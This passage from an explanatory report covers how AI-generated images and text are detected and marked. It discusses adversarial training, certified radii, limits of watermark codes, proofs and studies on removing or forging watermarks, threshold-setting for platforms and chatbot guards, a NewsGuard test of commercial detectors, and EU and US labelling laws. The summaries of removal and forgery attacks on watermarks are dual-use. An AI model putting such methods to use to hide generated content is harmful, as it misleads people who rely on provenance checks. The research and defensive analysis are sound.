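| Source of the test images | Detector the opponent used to prepare them | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
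|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as in training | Same design | 85.7% | 16.1% |
| Same collection as in training | Different design | 68.7% | 14.4% |
| Another collection | Same design | 53.0% | 55.7% |
| Another collection | Different design | 55.8% | 54.1% |

The gain was large on familiar images but almost disappeared on unfamiliar ones. The attack did not cause all the errors on the unfamiliar collection, since the ordinary detectors had an AUROC of only 0.798 on its untouched images. On the paper's separate measure of relative improvement, this strategy gained 14% and 19% on unfamiliar images, while another lost 37% and 34%.

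Adversarial training didn't noticeably harm performance on untouched images here. AUROC on the familiar collection was 0.954 with ordinary training and between 0.943 and 0.955 with the adversarial strategies. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) warns that such training often considerably lowers accuracy on untouched images, so a team has to check its own detector for this effect.

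### Certified radii

Adversarial training protects only against the kinds of attack it includes. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against every alteration below a certain size, called the certified radius. A program makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each and runs the detector on all of them. The most common verdict becomes the final one. If the detector gives that verdict on at least a share *p* of noisy copies, no alteration smaller than

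*r* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can change it. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to all the pixel values.

Because the program has to estimate *p* from a limited number of copies, certifying a large radius takes a lot of computation. If all *n* copies get the same verdict, *p* is at least about 1 − 3/*n* at 95% confidence. With σ = 0.25 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, 100 copies certify a radius of 0.25 × 1.88 = 0.47. With 100,000 copies, the radius is 0.25 × 4.01 = 1.00, so using a thousand times as many copies roughly doubles the radius. *RRISE* (2026) gives a time of over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor for certifying 50,000 images with up to 100,000 copies each, or nearly two minutes per image. Stronger noise also enlarges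 the radius, but it hides more of the traces the detector needs.

Even a radius of 1.00 is small. A 512 by 512 pixel colour image contains 786,432 values, and an alteration of size 1.00 spread evenly over them changes each by about 0.3 of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Shifting a detailed picture sideways by a single pixel can easily change it more. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness doesn't yet amount to security, and notes that smoothing covers only changes that add something to the pixel values.

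Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, applied smoothing to watermarks. In the version that worked best, a program reads the watermark from every noisy copy and takes the median share of matching bits. For alterations up to size σ, this median stays between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the results for the unaltered image. If a detector requires 41 of 48 bits to match, and the 16th percentile for a marked image is 43, no alteration up to that size can remove the watermark. The upper limit protects against forgery in the same way. Both guarantees hold even if the opponent knows the watermark and the decoder, but neither covers larger alterations.

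*Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) warns that training a watermark to be robust can also leak information about the user whose mark an image carries.

### Error-correcting codes

Watermark designers can also use an error-correcting code, which spreads the mark over many bits so that a detector can recognise it when some are wrong. The pseudorandom codes in some diffusion watermarks work this way. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, proved how many errors such a scheme can withstand. If each position holds one of *q* symbols, the limit is a share of

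1 − 1/*q*

of the positions. For bits, *q* is 2 and the limit is one half. With four symbols it would be three quarters.

If an opponent flips each bit with a probability of 50%, the result is a random string, whatever the original was. A detector that flags such strings must flag unmarked random strings just as often, so its TPR equals its FPR. Below a 50% error rate, a longer code can compensate for errors. If 45% of 1,000 bits are wrong, 550 still match on average, which is 3.2 standard deviations above the 500 expected by chance. With 10,000 bits and the same share of errors, the difference is 10 standard deviations. However, an image or text can hold only a limited number of bits.

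Francati and colleagues found that one ordinary edit erased a recent diffusion watermark by changing about half of its hidden bits, while leaving the pictures visually intact. The watermark's code met its mathematical guarantee, but that guarantee covers errors in bits, and a small visible change can cause many such errors.

Other designs are meant to withstand opponents who learn from the detector's answers. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) proves a watermark secure against an opponent who can submit images to the detector in batches. The answers depend almost entirely on the changing part of the secret, so they reveal essentially nothing about the fixed part.

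### The impossibility of strong watermarks

Zhang and colleagues asked whether any watermark could withstand every practical attack. They call a watermark strong if no opponent with limited computing power can remove it without significantly lowering the quality of the output. A weak watermark resists only a specified set of changes. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

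1. The opponent can judge how well an output answers the prompt.
2. The opponent can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough such changes can lead from one good answer to any other within a practical time.

In the proof, an opponent keeps making small changes to an answer and rejects any that make it worse. After enough steps, the result is close to a random draw from all the good answers, and that draw doesn't depend on the original answer or the watermark's key. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would therefore flag the final answer only about once in a thousand times. The opponent needs neither the key nor a model as capable as the one that wrote the original.

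The final answer has to be as good as the original, but it needn't have the same meaning. A student only needs another essay that would get the same grade. Someone who needs a particular false statement in a particular leaked document has less freedom to change the text.

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions on text. To see whether the starting point stops mattering, they altered texts up to a thousand times and used language models to identify which of two originals each had come from. The models were right in all 4,555 tests. This is good evidence that the process is far slower than the proof requires. But it doesn't show that removal fails, because a text can lose its watermark long before it loses every trace of its origin.

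There may also be good answers that small changes can never reach. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* a few words at a time, with a good story at every step. The proof requires such a path, although larger changes or brief drops in quality might get around the problem.

To test the assumption about quality, they compared automatic judges with human opinions on 795 altered texts. The best judge reached an F1 of 77.4%, and its mistakes would accumulate over many steps. In their removal tests, an average of 26.1% of attempts erased the watermark, and only 10.5% also preserved quality according to human reviewers. Zhang and colleagues had relied on GPT-4 to assess the final texts, which may partly explain why they found so little damage.

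The 10.5% is an average over 21 combinations of watermark and attack, with results from 0% to 48.6%. A determined opponent would look for the combination that works best. The study also had only ten volunteer reviewers, and it used language models from 2024 and early 2025. Zhang and colleagues predicted that their assumptions would become easier to satisfy as models improved, and newer models should be better at judging quality.

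*Disappearing Ink* (2025) raises a different objection to the proof, this time about program code. It argues that an attacker often can't check whether an altered program still does everything the user asked for, so the proof's assumption about quality fails. But the paper also shows that some code watermarks can be broken in another way, so its objection doesn't make those watermarks secure.

Like the proofs about filters for harmful text, the theorem gives no failure rate for a particular watermark.

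### Casual misuse and determined opponents

A weak watermark can still help keep AI-generated text out of training data, make cheating and misinformation harder, and trace exact copies, according to Zhang and colleagues. Most people who paste a chatbot's answer into an essay probably don't put it through a thousand rounds of changes. Ordinary edits matter more in their case, and these can still damage a watermark. OpenAI found this when it tested textGrain, the text watermark it announced in October 2026, on passages with some words replaced.

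A detector's average true positive rate (TPR) over all users can hide poor performance against people determined to evade it. Suppose 1,000 generated images reach a platform, 950 from casual users and 50 from determined evaders, and the detector catches 95% of the first group and 10% of the second. Its overall TPR is about 91%, but it misses about 48 images from casual users and 45 from evaders. The evaders supply 5% of the images but nearly half of the misses. If their images are also the most harmful, the platform needs to know the TPR for each group, and a test on ordinary uploads measures only the rate for casual users.

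## Setting a threshold and acting on a flag

A platform that knows its detector's error rates still has to decide how high a score must be before it acts. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, so two organisations can sensibly use different thresholds with the same detector.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

Suppose an item has a probability *p* of being a target, meaning generated or harmful. A false alarm costs *C*_fp and a miss costs *C*_fn. Flagging the item costs (1 − *p*) × *C*_fp on average, because a flag does damage only if the item is genuine or harmless. Passing it costs *p* × *C*_fn on average. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

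*p* > *C*_fp / (*C*_fp + *C*_fn)

Someone has to decide how many times worse one mistake is than the other, but they don't have to put an absolute value on either, because only the ratio matters. Souverain (2025) notes in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* that this decision reflects the moral choices of whoever runs the detector. The ratios below are invented.

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm : cost of a miss | Act when *p* exceeds |
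|---|---|---|
| Newsroom holds back a reader's photograph to check it | 1 : 19 | 5% |
| Newsroom tells readers that a photograph is fake | 19 : 1 | 95% |
| Platform labels an upload as AI-generated | 4 : 1 | 80% |
| Chatbot blocks a reply that may help someone build a weapon | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| Chatbot blocks a reply that may be rude | 3 : 1 | 75% |

The newsroom needs one threshold for holding a photograph back and a higher one for publicly calling it fake. Holding back a genuine picture for an hour does little harm compared with publishing a fake, but publicly calling a genuine picture fake can discredit the photographer and hide a real event. On the example platform, where 2% of images are generated, 27% of the detector's flags were correct. A newsroom with the same mix of images should hold back a flagged picture, but the platform shouldn't label flagged pictures as generated.

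Suppose 4.2% of the chatbot guard's flags are correct, as in the earlier example with a million prompts. The guard would then block about 23 harmless replies for every harmful one. Blocking that many harmless replies is justified to stop a possible weapons answer, but far from justified to stop a rude one.

A team can also compare two thresholds directly. Suppose a strict setting catches 60% of generated images and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine ones, while a lenient setting catches 90% and wrongly flags 5%. Among the platform's 100,000 images, the lenient setting catches 600 more fakes and causes 4,802 more false alarms. The lenient setting is better only if a miss does more than eight times as much harm as a false alarm. This platform considers a false alarm the worse mistake, so it should choose the strict setting.

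### Calibrating scores

The cost rule requires a probability, but a detector's score often isn't one, even if it looks like one. A detector is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the items it scores at 0.9 are targets. Calibration holds only for a particular mix of items. If a detector is calibrated on equal numbers of generated and genuine images, a score of 0.97 means a 97% probability that the image is generated. In a feed where only 2% of images are generated, the same score means a probability of about 40%.

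A platform can calibrate a detector on its own traffic by sampling items across the whole range of scores, determining which are targets, and calculating the share of targets in each band of scores. If 60 of 200 images scoring between 0.90 and 0.95 turn out to be generated, an image in that band has about a 30% chance of being generated, give or take 6 points. The sample should contain extra items from the top bands, because high scores are rare. It should also include items that the detector passed, because checking only flagged items reveals nothing about misses.

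The hard part is establishing which items are actually AI-generated or harmful. Reviewers do little better than chance when they judge images by eye, so they need original files or a reliable upload history. They can judge harmful text against the written policy, although they will disagree about some cases. The team has to repeat this work when the traffic changes, for instance when a war or an election brings a wave of fakes.

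### Leaving a case undecided

A detector doesn't have to give a verdict on every item. It can return "undecided" and send the item to a reviewer. If a review costs *R* and always finds the right answer, it is the cheapest choice when

*R* / *C*_fn < *p* < 1 − *R* / *C*_fp

Suppose a review costs the platform 1 unit, a missed fake costs 5 and a wrong label costs 20. To minimize its expected cost, the platform should pass images with a probability of being fake below 20%, label those above 95% and review the rest. A flagged image with a 27% probability of being fake therefore goes to review. Reviewing all 6,700 flagged images would cost 6,700 units and prevent 1,800 missed fakes, which would have cost 9,000 units.

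The undecided range widens as mistakes become more serious. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) describes a missile strike that killed more than 150 people at an Iranian school, most of them children. Iran released a video as evidence that the missile was American. Dismissing such a video if it were real would discard evidence of who carried out the strike, and accepting it if it were fake would blame the wrong country. If either mistake is a thousand times as bad as having to investigate, skipping the investigation is justified only when the probability that the video is fake is below 0.1% or above 99.9%.

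### Combining evidence

Odds make it easy to combine several results. Each result multiplies the odds by a factor, which is its probability among targets divided by its probability among non-targets:

odds after = odds before × factor₁ × factor₂ × …

On the example platform, a hit from the classifier multiplies the odds that an image is generated by 18, bringing them to 18 to 49, or 27%. The platform then checks the image for a watermark. If half of generated images carry a readable one, the other half test negative, as do almost all genuine images. Finding no watermark therefore multiplies the odds by about 0.5, to 9 to 49, or about 16%. If the check finds a watermark, and its false positive rate is 0.1%, the factor is 0.5 / 0.001 = 500 and the probability rises to 99.5%.

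The extra check changes what the platform should do. At 27% it would review the image. At 16% it should let the image pass, and at 99.5% it can add a label without a review.

Multiplying the factors is valid only if the results are independent within each group. A hit from the classifier must not make a watermark more or less likely among generated images, or among genuine ones. This can easily be false, for example if the classifier was trained mainly on images from companies that use watermarks. Perhaps 70% of the fakes it catches then carry one, so the factor for finding no watermark is 0.3 instead of 0.5, and the probability is 10% instead of 16%.

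Correlated errors matter even more when a platform combines similar detectors, which may misjudge the same blurred or compressed photographs. If a second classifier had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, flags from both would raise the odds to 18 × 18 = 324 to 49, a probability of 87%. If the second instead flags 95% of the fakes that the first caught and 60% of the photographs that the first wrongly flagged, its flag multiplies the odds by only 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, and the probability is 37%. A platform can avoid assuming independence by counting how often each combination of results occurs among the generated and genuine items in its calibration sample.

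### Genuine war photographs flagged as fake

*Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. In late April and early May 2026, NewsGuard gave five commercial detectors 15 genuine images related to the war between the United States and Iran, from sources such as Reuters and the Associated Press. The detectors wrongly labeled a genuine image as AI-generated in 10 of 75 verdicts (13.33%). NewsGuard also had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok make a lightly edited copy of each image, with better lighting and a blurred background.

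| Detector | Genuine images flagged | Lightly edited copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% |
| AI or Not | 6.67% | 87% |
| Hive | 0% | 27% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% |

A detector that raised no false alarms on 15 images could still have a false positive rate of up to about 18%, so the test can't reliably rank the better detectors. Sightengine's cautious flagging also meant that it detected only 5 of 15 copies that AI had altered to change their meaning, for example by adding a missile strike, while AI or Not detected all 15.

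Flagging the lightly edited copies is arguably correct, since an AI tool did process them, but a reader who sees "AI-generated" will probably conclude that the event never happened. At least one detector disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images, so trying several tools would often leave a user more confused.

Blachez and colleagues counted a score of 50% or more as a verdict that the image was AI-generated. That threshold is right only if a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, and calling a genuine war photograph fake is arguably worse. War photographs are also unusually hard to classify. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that compression, resizing, blur, high contrast and odd lighting can all cause false alarms, and that pictures from conflict zones often have several of these features.

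People can use such errors to deny real events. After rumours that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister posted a video of himself in a café. Social media users shared a result from Hive's detector, which gave a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated, and claimed this proved he was dead. Other pictures from the café confirmed that the video was genuine. A filter or light edit that blurred the background had apparently misled the detector.

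Fakes make it easier for people to deny real evidence, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Anyone can call an embarrassing video fake without a detector, but a wrong score from a well-known company's detector makes the denial more convincing. Correcting the error also takes more work than posting a screenshot of the score.

### After an image is flagged

A flag on an image should normally start an investigation. A reviewer can run a reverse image search for the earliest copy. A copy from before image generators existed shows that the image isn't AI-generated, although its caption may still be false. The reviewer can also ask whoever posted the image for the original file and the shots taken just before and after it. Another option is to compare the scene with other pictures of the same place, as people did with Netanyahu's café.

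These checks help most when they don't depend on the traces the detector used. Checking the same pixels again is likely to repeat the detector's mistake. A reviewer who sees the score first may also follow it, so a platform can hide the score until the reviewer has formed an opinion.

The wording of a label should match the evidence. "Contains a Google watermark" is a narrower claim than "AI-generated", and both are narrower than "false". Removing an image usually also requires a finding that it is harmful, since most generated images break no rule. People whose images are labeled need a way to appeal, because they may have the original file that the reviewer lacked.

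### After text is flagged

There is rarely time to investigate a chatbot's flagged reply. The system can block the reply and show a refusal, or have the model rewrite it without the harmful part. Rewriting suits an answer that is mostly useful, such as medical advice with one dangerous detail. The guard has to check the new version too, because the model may reword the harmful content without removing it.

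Escalation sends the conversation to a slower, more accurate classifier or to a person. It makes most sense for credible threats and signs of suicide risk, where blocking one reply doesn't remove the danger. A log records the text, the score, the policy version and the action taken. Reviewers can use it to find mistakes and recalibrate the guard. It also stores some of the most sensitive things users write, so a company should limit who can read it and for how long.

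Each action has its own threshold because a false alarm does more harm with some actions than with others. An unnecessary rewrite delays the user by a second or two, while an unnecessary refusal leaves them without an answer. A company might therefore use one calibrated score to log replies above 1%, rewrite those above 10% and block those above 50%.

Detection is only part of the response to misuse. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) lists policies, classifiers, reporting channels and enforcement alongside the company's marks on images.

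### Legal duties to mark content

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable form. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

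The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out one way to comply. Images, audio and video generally need both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Text in a chat can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and passages shorter than 200 tokens are exempt. Companies may also keep logs of their outputs to help recognise them later. The first draft required this "where necessary", according to the law firm Freshfields.

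Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act also applies to companies that don't sign. By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) had listed 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the part on marking and detection, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs. Midjourney and xAI, the maker of Grok, were not on the list.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026 for services with more than a million monthly users. It required them to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free public detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI disclosure rules become operative* (2026). The law doesn't cover text. On 30 September, a new law, SB 1000, removed the user threshold and rewrote the detection and provenance duties, with immediate effect, as Morrison Foerster's *California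 Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports. China requires both hidden and visible labels on text, images, video and audio, according to the policy institute CEPA.

The main technical objection is that no marking method meets all four of the EU's requirements: effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, compared five methods for text and found that none met every requirement. Even when a watermark is combined with signed metadata, an attacker can strip the metadata and then change the meaning of the watermarked text.

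Forging a watermark can also be cheap. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* cites ETH Zurich research in which an attacker queried a watermarked model and learned to put its mark on human writing. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time and cost less than $50. It targeted schemes published by 2024, so these results may not apply to the systems companies use now.

CEPA objects that a text watermark shows only that AI was involved, so it could count against an analyst who did all the research and used a model only to polish the English. This is a strong argument against punishing people because of a watermark, but a weaker one against watermarking text, since a platform can still use watermarks to look for automated spam.

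The law makes some allowance for these weaknesses. Article 50(2) requires marks to meet its standards only "as far as this is technically feasible", and SB 1000 states that provenance technology "is still developing", according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reports that the Trump administration, which opposes most state regulation of AI, could challenge California's rules in court.

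### Legal duties to provide a detector

Marks are useful only to people who can read them, so Article 50(2) also requires outputs to be detectable. Under the Code, each company provides a free detector for its own marks. The detector must show whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or something else, and the company must delete the submitted file immediately after the check. Users can download a signed copy of the result that includes a hash of the file and the time of the check, which could help someone contest an accusation.

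The Code doesn't require classifiers that work without a mark. Bontcheva and colleagues say such tools were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the Act's standards. The test results for images support that judgement, but it seems harsh for long English texts that a model wrote in full.

Companies may restrict text-watermark detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, until more reliable detectors exist. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes such an arrangement, in which eligible organisations can apply to use the text detector. Anyone can check a file for Claude's signed metadata, but someone accused on the basis of a text watermark can't repeat the test.

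Another objection is that the Code sets no maximum false positive rate. Companies must demonstrate "low error rates", but they may use their own benchmarks until common ones exist, so their figures will be as hard to compare as the published detection rates for text watermarks.

The news-industry standards body IPTC (2026) points out that signatories have until 2 February 2027 to spare people from trying one company's detector after another. They can agree on a standard way to pass queries between detectors, build a shared detector, or add a public signpost that directs users to the right detector. A signpost would save a lot of computing, but someone who wants to hide a file's origin could try to remove it.

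### Legal duties to tell the audience

Article 50(4) applies to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, rather than to the companies that provide it. Deployers must disclose that a deepfake is artificial, at the latest when people first see it. The same applies to AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A discreet notice is enough for obvious satire, fiction and art.

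The Code's standard label is the letters "AI", placed where people will notice it without clicking. The Code also encourages deployers to say whether AI generated or modified the content, and what it changed. This would help with cases like NewsGuard's lightly edited photographs, where "AI" alone could suggest that the whole scene was invented. Since this detail is optional, many deployers will probably leave it out.

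The exemption for reviewed text is sensible if an editor checks the facts, because readers then have someone to hold responsible. But it also leaves a large gap, because a publisher can print an article written almost entirely by a model, without telling readers, after what may be only a brief review.

China's requirement for visible labels is broader and easier to apply, because nobody has to decide whether a picture is deceptive or a topic is of public interest. But a rule that covers birthday cards as well as fake battlefield images produces many unimportant labels, and people may stop noticing them. According to CEPA, South Korea requires clear labels on deepfakes but lets providers choose how to disclose other generated content.

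All these rules work only if people follow them. Someone who makes a fake to influence an election has good reason to leave the label off, and if honest users label their images, viewers may mistake an unlabelled fake for a genuine photograph.
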